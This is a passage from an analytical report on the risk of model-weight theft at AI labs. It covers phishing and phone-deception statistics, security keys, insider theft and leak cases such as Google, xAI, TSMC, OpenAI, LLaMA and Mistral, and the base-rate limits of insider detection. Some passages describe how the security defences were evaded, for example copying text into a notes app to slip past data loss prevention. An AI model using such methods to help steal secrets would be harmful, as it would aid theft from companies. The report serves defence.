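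Those participants knew that every message was fake, so the percentages do not predict real clicks. The survey also found that as the emails became more personal, participants who would not click became more likely to delete the message and less likely to report it, which may matter more to a security team. If real employees do the same, a company targeted by a well-researched campaign could receive few reports from the people who recognized it.

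Only some of the people who click on a phishing link go on to enter their password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails. In the campaigns that also tracked login details, staff entered them in response to 3.0 percent. The two figures cover different sets of campaigns, but they suggest that about a quarter of clicks end in a stolen login. At that ratio, the German trial's 10 percent click rate would mean about 48 stolen logins in a company of 2,000.

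### What training achieves

Many organisations train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied this at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, using ten fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees over eight months. The centre randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw some kind of lesson after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, whose average click rate was about 14 percent.

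The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about an Outlook password caught 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy caught 30.8 percent. If a company sends an email that is hard to spot as phishing in January and an easier one in June, its staff will appear to improve even without training. Ho and colleagues suggest this could help explain why earlier studies without an untrained comparison group looked more encouraging.

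More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The compulsory annual course made no measurable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

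An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021), followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months and found that those who received lessons clicked on simulated phishing emails more often than those who did not. Hydari and colleagues suggest this may be because people who click on a simulated email and suffer no consequences become bolder. In their data, lessons that used emotion or explained clearly how to report an email largely removed the tendency to click again, so better lessons may help where ordinary ones do not.

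Hydari and colleagues also found that staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people rather than an effect of the earlier click. Still, a company can't solve the problem by finding a few careless employees. At UC San Diego Health, 56 percent of staff clicked at least once in eight months.

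### Why security keys resist fake login pages

A stronger defence is to have employees log in with a security key or passkey, so that an employee who is fooled by a caller has no code to hand over. A security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone. A passkey does the same job with software on the phone or computer itself.

When an employee registers a security key with a website, the key creates a pair of mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private number secret and gives the public one to the website. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge. The browser adds the address of the page the employee is actually visiting, and the key uses its private number to sign the result. The website checks the signature with the public number.

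A security key has nothing registered for a fake page's address, so it won't produce a signature that the attacker can use on the real site. This holds even if the employee believes everything the caller says. A six-digit code works for anyone who types it in time, which is why the BlackFile callers could use one. Their cover story was a compulsory move to passkeys, a change that would have blocked their fake login page. Larsen and colleagues recommend security keys and passkeys against such calls.

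Google began requiring security keys for its staff in early 2017. In 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since then. Google reported this result itself and had no comparison group, but no trial of employee training has come close to it.

A security key protects only the login. Malicious software on a laptop can copy the session after the employee logs in, and the website will usually accept the copy without requiring the key again. Attackers can also exploit account recovery. Employees lose keys, and if the help desk will replace one after a phone call, an attacker needs only a convincing call. A company that requires keys but still accepts a code when someone says the key isn't working has a similar weakness.

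An employee can also approve a malicious program after logging in with a security key. In 2025, the UNC6040 callers guided employees to the genuine settings page of Salesforce, a customer-records service, and had them enter a code that connected the attackers' program, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025). Some of these programs were named "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story. A security key could not detect the attack because the page was genuine and the employee was authorized to use it. Google advises letting only a few trusted administrators connect new programs.

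In June 2025, more than eight years after Google began requiring security keys, the group reached one of Google's own Salesforce systems through similar activity.

### From one deceived employee to the weights

Google lost little in that theft. The system held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses, and the attackers took basic, largely public information. Google is one of the world's leading AI developers, but the system they broke into was far removed from its models.

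In a large company, somebody will almost certainly fall for a deception. Suppose each of 2,000 employees has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The attacker can then expect around 20 successes, and the probability that every employee resists is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Training as effective as that at UC San Diego Health, which cut clicks by about an eighth, would reduce the 20 to 17 or 18.

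In practice, one employee who reports a suspicious call can lead the security team to warn everyone else, so the attempts are not independent. But the attacker doesn't need all 2,000 attempts, because 300 independent ones would already give a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

The odds are very different if only certain employees are useful to the attacker. In the table below, 40 of the 2,000 employees can copy the weights, and the chance of deceiving any one person is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The lower figure represents a company with strong login protection. All of these numbers are illustrative.

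| What the attacker needs | At 1% per person | At 0.1% per person |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 2,000 employees | Almost 100% | 86% |
| Any one of the 40 with access to the weights | 33% | 4% |
| Any two of those 40 | 6% | 0.08% |

The last row applies if the company requires a second person with access to approve any copying. Giving fewer people access and requiring this second approval lowers the risk far more than training all 2,000 employees. Better login protection alone still leaves an 86 percent chance that somebody lets the attacker in, so it helps most when combined with these limits.

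These figures are for a single round of attempts. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being deceived in each round, five independent rounds raise the chance of deceiving at least one of the 40 to 87 percent, although each round gives the company another opportunity to notice.

The figure of 40 may also be an undercount, because an administrator who cannot read the weights may be able to give someone else permission to read them, and a help-desk worker may be able to reset a researcher's login. If 60 such people work alongside the 40 researchers, the chance of deceiving at least one person with useful access in a single round rises from 33 to 63 percent. Google's investigators have seen attackers increasingly target IT support staff, who can open other people's accounts.

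An ordinary account can also help an attacker reach one with more access. It may show who works on which system, how colleagues write to one another and whom they ask for help. Mandiant describes intruders who took over a mailbox and used it to send phishing emails to others in the same organisation. A researcher may well be more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger, so the 1 percent figure may be too low for this second deception.

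Czybik and colleagues advise organisations to assume that some people will click on phishing links, give each account only the permissions its owner needs, and divide the network so that an intruder can't move freely. For an AI lab, this also means separating permission to use a model from permission to copy it. Many employees need to query an unreleased model. An attacker with one of their logins could query it too, but would still need a second deception or a software flaw to get the weights.

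BlackFile claimed in its ransom notes to have stolen terabytes of data, so the size of a model's weights gives little protection if nobody is watching for theft. But in one of the UNC6040 thefts, the attacker copied the data in small pieces and had only about 10 percent of it when the victim noticed and cut off access. A model will not run on a tenth of its weights, though a blackmailer could still use a tenth of a customer list.

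## Insider theft and leak cases at AI and chip companies

Unlike an employee tricked by an impostor on the phone, an insider deliberately misuses their access, and they don't need to break in because the company has already given them that access. In the public cases at AI and chip companies, employees mostly took or sought code, designs and documents. The two known leaks of a strong model's weights apparently came from people outside the developer who had authorized copies.

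### How an insider arises

Some insiders are ordinary employees recruited by outsiders. In 2019, American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of looking up private account information for Saudi officials (Justice Department, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). Some of the accounts belonged to critics of the Saudi government. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* also mentions payments to him from a Saudi official. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

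A recruiter can also use threats. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. Anthropic also said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". If hired, those applicants would be insiders from their first day, without anyone having to recruit them.

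Other insiders act on their own initiative. They may want money or a better job, or they may resent their employer. Some act on their beliefs, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when he copied secret documents from the US National Security Agency while working there as a contractor.

The table below matches these origins to the techniques that RAND lists under human intelligence.

| How the insider arises | Closest RAND technique | Cases |
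|---|---|---|
| An outsider offers money, favours or a shared cause | Bribes and cooperation | Twitter; TSMC (alleged) |
| An outsider makes threats | Extortion | None of the cases here |
| An outsider gets someone hired | Candidate placement | North Korean IT workers |
| The developer gives a copy to a partner or customer | Organisationally approved access | LLaMA; Mistral |
| The employee acts alone | None | Ding; Li (alleged) |

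None of these cases is an example of RAND's remaining technique, organisational leverage, which puts pressure on a whole company. RAND's list has no technique that matches an employee who acts alone, because it describes what an outside attacker can do. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many human intelligence techniques are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that insiders' methods extend well beyond human intelligence.

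It can be hard to tell a recruited employee from one who acts alone. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about three weeks before a Chinese start-up emailed him about a senior job. He may have started on his own and then found a company willing to pay for what he knew, or earlier conversations may have prompted him.

### Two thousand pages from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres that train and run its large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* sets out the charges in his 2024 indictment. Prosecutors said that he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had copied more than 500 by May 2023.

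Google had ordinary defences. It logged employees' file transfers, required a second proof of identity at login and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors certain transfers out of the network. Prosecutors said Ding got around that system by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them.

During this time he was also working for other companies. The start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, and he spent almost five months in China helping it raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

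Google detected an upload that month. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He then downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, more than 19 months after the first upload, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, as Fortune (2024) reported.

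In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven economic espionage counts because prosecutors had proved neither. He wrote that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in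 prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

Pasting the material into a notes application would not have worked for model weights. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, and two terabytes of weights are more than 300,000 times larger. Google's handling of the upload it detected is still relevant to weight theft. Google had identified the right person and the right files three weeks before it understood what he was doing, and it accepted his explanation.

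### Files taken to the next job

Ding wanted to build a business on Google's methods. Two other cases also concern people whose next employer could have used what they knew.

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI and helped train its Grok models. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal system in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. He allegedly renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said it discovered the copying in a review of its security logs about two weeks after he resigned, and that he admitted in a meeting with his lawyer present that he had taken files.

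In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor of xAI. xAI separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached xAI staff to get the company's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI file a new version. If Li took the files, the public record doesn't show that anyone asked him to.

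TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, discovered a case of suspected insider theft through routine monitoring in 2025. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people that August. Chen Li-ming was a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The other two were engineers still working at TSMC.

Prosecutors said Chen asked his former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process, 2-nanometre. He allegedly wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for that process. Taiwanese media reported that the engineers photographed confidential material on their screens. Prosecutors asked for prison terms of up to 14 years. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron dismissed Chen and said it had found no evidence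 that the information had reached third parties.

If the allegations are true, the TSMC case involved recruitment by a former colleague rather than a spy. Employees might be more willing to help a former colleague than a stranger. Photographing a screen with a phone also leaves no file transfer for a security team to detect. This method works well for stealing a chip recipe, which may fit on a few hundred screens, but is useless for stealing model weights.

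### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, about two days after he allegedly installed it. Its contents were encrypted.

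Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), security staff that day opened a bag left in another room and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

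Prosecutors said Alfozan prepared partly by using an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers, according to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Such a tool can save an insider weeks of searching, but it also keeps a record of the questions, which prosecutors can quote.

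Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it has no evidence that customer data or source code was stolen.

A former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room has not been charged with espionage, and prosecutors have not said what he wanted the recordings for. They say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. They also say he was days away from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he planned to spend his paternity leave there and had bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, as reported in ABC News'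 *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

Even if the jury convicts him, the case will have little direct bearing on weight theft, because a recorder can capture plans, research results and perhaps details of a model's architecture, but not its weights. Former employees told Reuters that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. OpenAI, which has since begun tightening its internal security, says the repository does not contain its weights. An ordinary engineer there may therefore find it much easier to steal the company's methods than its weights.

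### Workers hired under false names

North Korea has run the best-documented campaign to place workers in foreign companies. Its IT workers made up most of the insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases. They apply for remote programming jobs under stolen or invented identities. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid accomplice keeps it running in a "laptop farm". The worker controls it from abroad, so the company sees an employee logging in from an American home.

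Christina Chapman ran one such farm in Arizona. Her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including some large technology companies, and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

KnowBe4, a security training company, reported in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers. The applicant passed four video interviews and a background check using a real American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4's security staff noticed malware loading on the new laptop almost as soon as the worker received it, and they cut off the laptop's access before the worker reached any company data. An impostor who installed nothing would have been harder to detect.

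Security keys and passkeys don't help against this kind of insider, because the impostor is the account's approved user and an accomplice can press the key. The company has to catch the deception during hiring, or notice later that the person who does the work is not the person it interviewed.

The workers mainly want wages, but some have also taken data. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers were copying companies' code to personal accounts and demanding ransoms. In June 2025, American prosecutors said one worker had opened technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of those files were subject to military export controls.

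No North Korean worker is publicly known to have reached a leading model's weights. Remote programming jobs seldom come with such access, and a worker who earns a steady salary has a reason not to attract attention. A state that wanted the weights more than the salary could use the same method to place a qualified researcher, then wait for them to be promoted to a role with access. That would take years and depend on one person's performance at work, but an OC4 intelligence agency has the resources to try it with several candidates.

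### The two leaks of actual weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that were among the strongest then available outside closed services. Meta offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and considered each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights, which totaled more than 200 gigabytes.

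Meta's own staff and the outside researchers it had approved had authorised access. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The leak happened soon after Meta began sending out copies, which suggests that an approved recipient was responsible, but someone could have lied on an application or obtained the files from a recipient. Meta acknowledged at the time that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

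In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tested it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given that customer authorised access to a copy.

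Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely to save space. It also contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify a copy, which may be how Mistral traced the leak. Tracing the leak didn't undo it, because anyone could already have downloaded the model.

RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both leaks, the developer had already sent copies elsewhere, and somebody then passed a copy on without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is compatible with RAND's count if "theft" means taking weights from the developer's own systems.

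### What the cases have in common

| Case | Access held | Taken or sought | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer for AI data centres | 2,000 pages on chips and software | Detected upload, then an investor talk | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; appealing |
| Li, xAI | Early engineer on Grok | Confidential files (alleged) | Review of security logs | Civil suit, filed August 2025 |
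| TSMC | Two current engineers | 2-nanometre process details (alleged) | Routine monitoring | Three people charged in August 2025 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer, not authorised to enter the room | Private conversations (alleged) | Staff found the recorder | Pleaded not guilty; trial in January 2027 |
| North Korean IT workers | Remote employees | Wages; sometimes code and technical files | Malware alerts and FBI investigations | Convictions of American accomplices |
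| LLaMA, Meta | Approved outside researchers | Weights | Public download link | Leaker not identified |
| Mistral | A customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Public upload | Traced to the customer |

The split between documents and weights has several possible explanations, and they lead to different conclusions about the risk.

One possible explanation is that weights are harder to steal, because they are large and fewer people can copy them. If so, that would be reassuring, since it would mean limits on access work.

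Another possible reason is that these insiders had no use for weights. An engineer who is changing jobs or founding a company benefits from know-how, which is easy to pass off as experience. A rival's finished model is far more incriminating, and OpenAI would have had little need for a copy of Grok. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer, so he needed Google's plans for one. If this is the main reason, the cases are weak evidence of what would happen if an insider worked for a state that wanted to run a model without safeguards.

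The available cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because no public record describes an employee who tried to copy weights and failed. Both are probably partly true. The second matters more for forecasting, because most employees would gain little from weights, while a government might gain a great deal.

The two leaks support the narrower conclusion that a developer that hands out copies of a model's weights quickly loses control of them, within about a week in Meta's case. Companies that sell only a model's answers don't take that risk with their customers, but they still face it wherever a copy of the weights runs on computers that another company manages.

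Most of these insiders also had limited access or little skill at hiding what they did. Ding gave a public talk under his own name, and the two leakers published the weights. Someone who quietly sold a copy to one buyer would have left much less evidence.

### Thefts that leave no defendant

Five of the seven rows describe people who worked for the company concerned, but court cases are a poor guide to whether employees are the main danger, because prosecutors need a defendant they can identify. Employees are easier to identify than hackers abroad because their employer has their name, address and activity logs, while a hacker may leave only an internet address that belongs to somebody else.

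Court records will overstate insiders' share of thefts if investigators can name a defendant much more often in insider cases than in outside hacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose spies steal secrets from AI companies 20 times through insiders and 20 times by hacking in from outside. If investigators can name a defendant in ten of the insider cases but only one of the hacks, insiders will make up 91 percent of the defendants even though they were involved in only half of the thefts.

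Prosecutors sometimes charge foreign hackers. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies, but none has stood trial. Foreign companies can be nearly as hard to prosecute. American prosecutors pursued Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, for 15 years over DuPont's trade secrets for making a white pigment. They dropped the case in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A jury had convicted Walter Liew, a California consultant who sold Pangang the secrets, in 2014.

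Court records, like breach reports, leave out some insider cases, for much the same reasons. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Those attacks could have used recruited employees as well as software flaws. The known court cases show that insiders can take valuable secrets from well-defended AI companies, but because the record is incomplete, they can't show whether insiders do so more often than hackers.

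### Judging employees by nationality

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but American prosecutors' experience suggests that a company that distrusted staff from certain countries would make many false accusations.

In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the more than 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted by then, although some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the programme the following month, saying it had created a perception of bias.

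The cases against Chen and Hu concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets, so they are an imperfect comparison with theft from an AI lab. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the legal scholar Andrew Kim, offers a closer comparison because it examines people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2015. Prosecutors failed to prove any serious crime against 22 percent of the defendants with Asian names, compared with 11 percent of the others. This could mean investigators needed less evidence to charge people of Asian descent, though the cases may have differed in other ways.

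The recent AI cases are more mixed. Ding stole from Google, but according to MLex, Chhabria called his case a "rare criminal trial" in which the jury convicted without enough evidence on one element of the crime, the link to the Chinese government. Ding had also argued that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but the court rejected that claim in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

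Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then released him on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In response to the defence's request for release, prosecutors said their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). So far, they have brought a charge only over the alleged recording, not the suspected foreign link.

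Screening by nationality would perform badly even if it had some statistical basis. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 500 of them from a country it distrusts. Assume, for argument, that five in 1,000 people from that country would steal for someone else, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. The lab should expect 2.5 thieves among the 500 and 1.5 among the other 1,500. If it excluded all 500, it would lose more than 497 honest people and still employ over a third of the expected thieves. A foreign government could also respond by recruiting citizens of other countries. Saudi officials, for example, paid Abouammo, an American employee of Twitter.

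A person's behavior is better evidence of insider theft than where they come from. Ding was running an undisclosed company, and someone used his badge to open a Google door while he was on another continent. An employer can check for both signs in anyone with access to its secrets.

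## How common malicious insiders are and how well they are detected

Nobody has published a count of how often employees of AI companies deliberately steal from their employers. Estimates from research on other workplaces range from about one malicious act a year for every 80 employees to one for every 12,000. Unless the true rate at AI companies is close to one for every 80, even an accurate test for malicious employees would flag more honest people than dishonest ones.

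### Convicted insiders and known spies

Court cases provide the most reliable facts about individual insiders. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 3,000 insider cases collected since 2001 by CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In each case, a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Financial companies were the victims in 28 percent of the cases that CERT sorted by industry, and information technology companies in 6.5 percent.

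The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) examines about 1,100 malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14 percent of them, and 21 percent worked with at least one outsider. The sample covers fraud, sabotage, misuse of access and theft of intellectual property, but not espionage, so it can't show how often governments recruit employees. Like other samples drawn from court records, it also leaves out insiders who were never caught, as the institute acknowledges in *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019).

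Spying for a government resembles weight theft more than most bank fraud does. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans known to have spied or tried to. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. Courts had convicted most of them, but the study also includes people who defected, died before trial or made a deal with prosecutors.

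Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, about 60 percent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the others, and friends or relatives recruited 11. Money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent, but 68 percent received no payment.

In the recent group, 43 percent of spies held no security clearance when they began spying, partly because Herbig counts offences such as illegal exports. Across the whole study, 62 people had no clearance, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who could see classified material.

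Neither CERT nor PERSEREC counted the employees who stayed honest, so their figures can't show what share of all employees become insiders.

### Thefts of nuclear material

Nuclear material resembles model weights in that few people can reach it and some governments want it badly. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other thefts, nobody noticed that the material was gone, which Bunn and Sagan consider a sign that insiders were responsible there too.

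In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had been a trusted employee for many years. Security staff can also steal. In one database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. At an AI lab, the administrators who run the access controls and read the logs are in a comparable position.

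These findings concern insiders' share of thefts, which can be large even if insiders rarely steal. Bunn (2017) notes in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* that major nuclear incidents involving insiders are rare. Insiders' share is also likely to be lower for weights, because hackers can copy weights from another country, whereas stealing uranium requires physical access. In one respect, though, weights are easier for an insider to steal, because copying them leaves the original in place and a stocktake would find nothing missing.

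### Malicious, careless and impersonated employees

Surveys can come closer to measuring a rate, because they ask organisations how many incidents they had in a year. The newest is the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), based on interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. Its sponsor, DTEX, sells software for managing insider risk.

The survey found an average of about 25 insider incidents per organisation, costing $19.5 million a year in total. Malicious insiders caused 27 percent of them, or 6.3 incidents per organisation, at a yearly cost of $4.7 million. Careless staff caused 53 percent, for instance by ignoring rules on confidential data or failing to install updates, and outsiders using stolen logins caused the other 20 percent. Using the totals to measure the threat from disloyal employees would therefore overstate both the incidents and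 the cost about fourfold.

Ponemon's malicious category includes any harmful, unethical or illegal use of access to data, so it could cover both a spy and a salesperson who takes a customer list to a new job.

Respondents to a 2017 survey cited by Gardner and colleagues knew or suspected that insiders were responsible for 20 percent of electronic crimes against their organisations. That figure is based partly on suspicion, and it doesn't show how many employees the organisations had.

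### A rough yearly rate

Dividing Ponemon's 6.3 malicious incidents by the average number of employees per organisation gives a yearly rate per employee. Ponemon doesn't state that average, only that the organisations ranged from fewer than 500 employees to more than 75,000, so the table shows the rate for three possible averages.

| Assumed employees per organisation | Malicious acts per 1,000 employees a year | Employees per malicious act a year |
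|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.6 | About 80 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | About 800 |
| 75,000 | 0.08 | About 12,000 |

The highest rate is 150 times the lowest. The middle row is a reasonable guess, but the survey doesn't confirm it. All three rates are probably too high for an ordinary employer, because Ponemon included only organisations that had suffered at least one serious insider incident. Undetected acts would make the true rate higher, and one employee may commit several acts, so there could be fewer malicious people than incidents.

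Known spies are far rarer. Among Herbig's 67 recent cases, 37 people held clearances, or about 1.4 new spies a year from 1990 to 2015. She doesn't give the size of the cleared workforce, but if it averaged three million people, about one in two million became a known spy each year. Even if 99 of every 100 spies went undetected, the annual rate would be about one in 21,000, which is below the Ponemon range.

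Stealing a leading model's weights is more serious than most of the acts Ponemon counts. So its rate per employee is probably closer to the figure for spies than to the survey's middle row, unless AI researchers are much more likely to steal than government staff with security clearances.

### How AI researchers differ from cleared staff

The American government investigates people before giving them a clearance and requires some of them to report foreign contacts, but the reporting rules are easy to break. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, hid his affair with a Chinese graduate student by giving a masculine version of her name on his disclosure forms. An AI company can ask its staff similar questions but has less power to check the answers.

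High pay probably makes AI researchers less likely to steal. A third of the 209 spies Herbig studied reportedly had trouble with debt, which should be less common among these researchers. But wealth doesn't rule out theft. An engineer whom xAI accused of theft in a lawsuit had just sold about $7 million of the company's stock.

Frequent job changes probably have the opposite effect. Dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245) were the two most common sources of stress in CERT's cases. AI researchers often move between direct competitors, and each move gives them a chance to take something with them.

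Many AI researchers also have family abroad, so a foreign government may be able to appeal to their loyalties or threaten their relatives. Staff with security clearances can have such ties too, but their own government considers those ties when it decides whether to grant a clearance.

Some AI researchers disagree strongly with their employer about safety or military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon AI contract. Very few people who disagree with an employer steal from it, but Herbig's data suggest that leaking on principle has become more common, or at least that prosecutors pursue it more often. None of the spies who began before 1990 gave information to the public, but seven of the 77 transfers or attempted transfers by those who began later were to the public. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who made the largest leaks, both held high-level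 clearances.

AI companies have also had less time than government agencies to build up their security. AsiaOne reported that some OpenAI employees were raising concerns about the company's practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. AI researchers may well be more likely than staff with security clearances to become malicious insiders, but no study has measured the difference.

### Fifty-four alerts for five insiders

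Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are malicious, and a test that catches 90 percent of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the test should catch 4.5 of the five and wrongly flag about 50 of the 4,995 honest employees. Only four or five of the roughly 54 alerts would point to a malicious insider.

In general, the probability that a flagged person is malicious is

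*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of staff who are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious staff the test catches and *f* is the share of honest staff it wrongly flags. Here *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, which gives 8 percent. If only one of the 5,000 were malicious, it would be less than 2 percent.

The test is still informative, because it raises the probability that a flagged person is malicious from 0.1 percent to 8 percent. Its usefulness depends on how the lab responds. Dismissing everyone flagged would remove four or five malicious employees along with about 50 honest ones, whereas a false alarm would do little harm if the lab only checked the 54 people's recent file transfers quietly.

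Software that monitors behaviour makes the problem worse because it repeats the test every day. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of staff each day would produce about five false alarms a day at this lab, or 1,250 in a working year. Investigators who see that many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

The lab could limit the test to the 40 people who can copy the weights. If those 40 are as honest as everyone else, an alert would be no more likely to be right. But a round of testing would produce a false alarm less than half the time, so the lab could investigate every alert thoroughly.

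### Polygraphs and background checks

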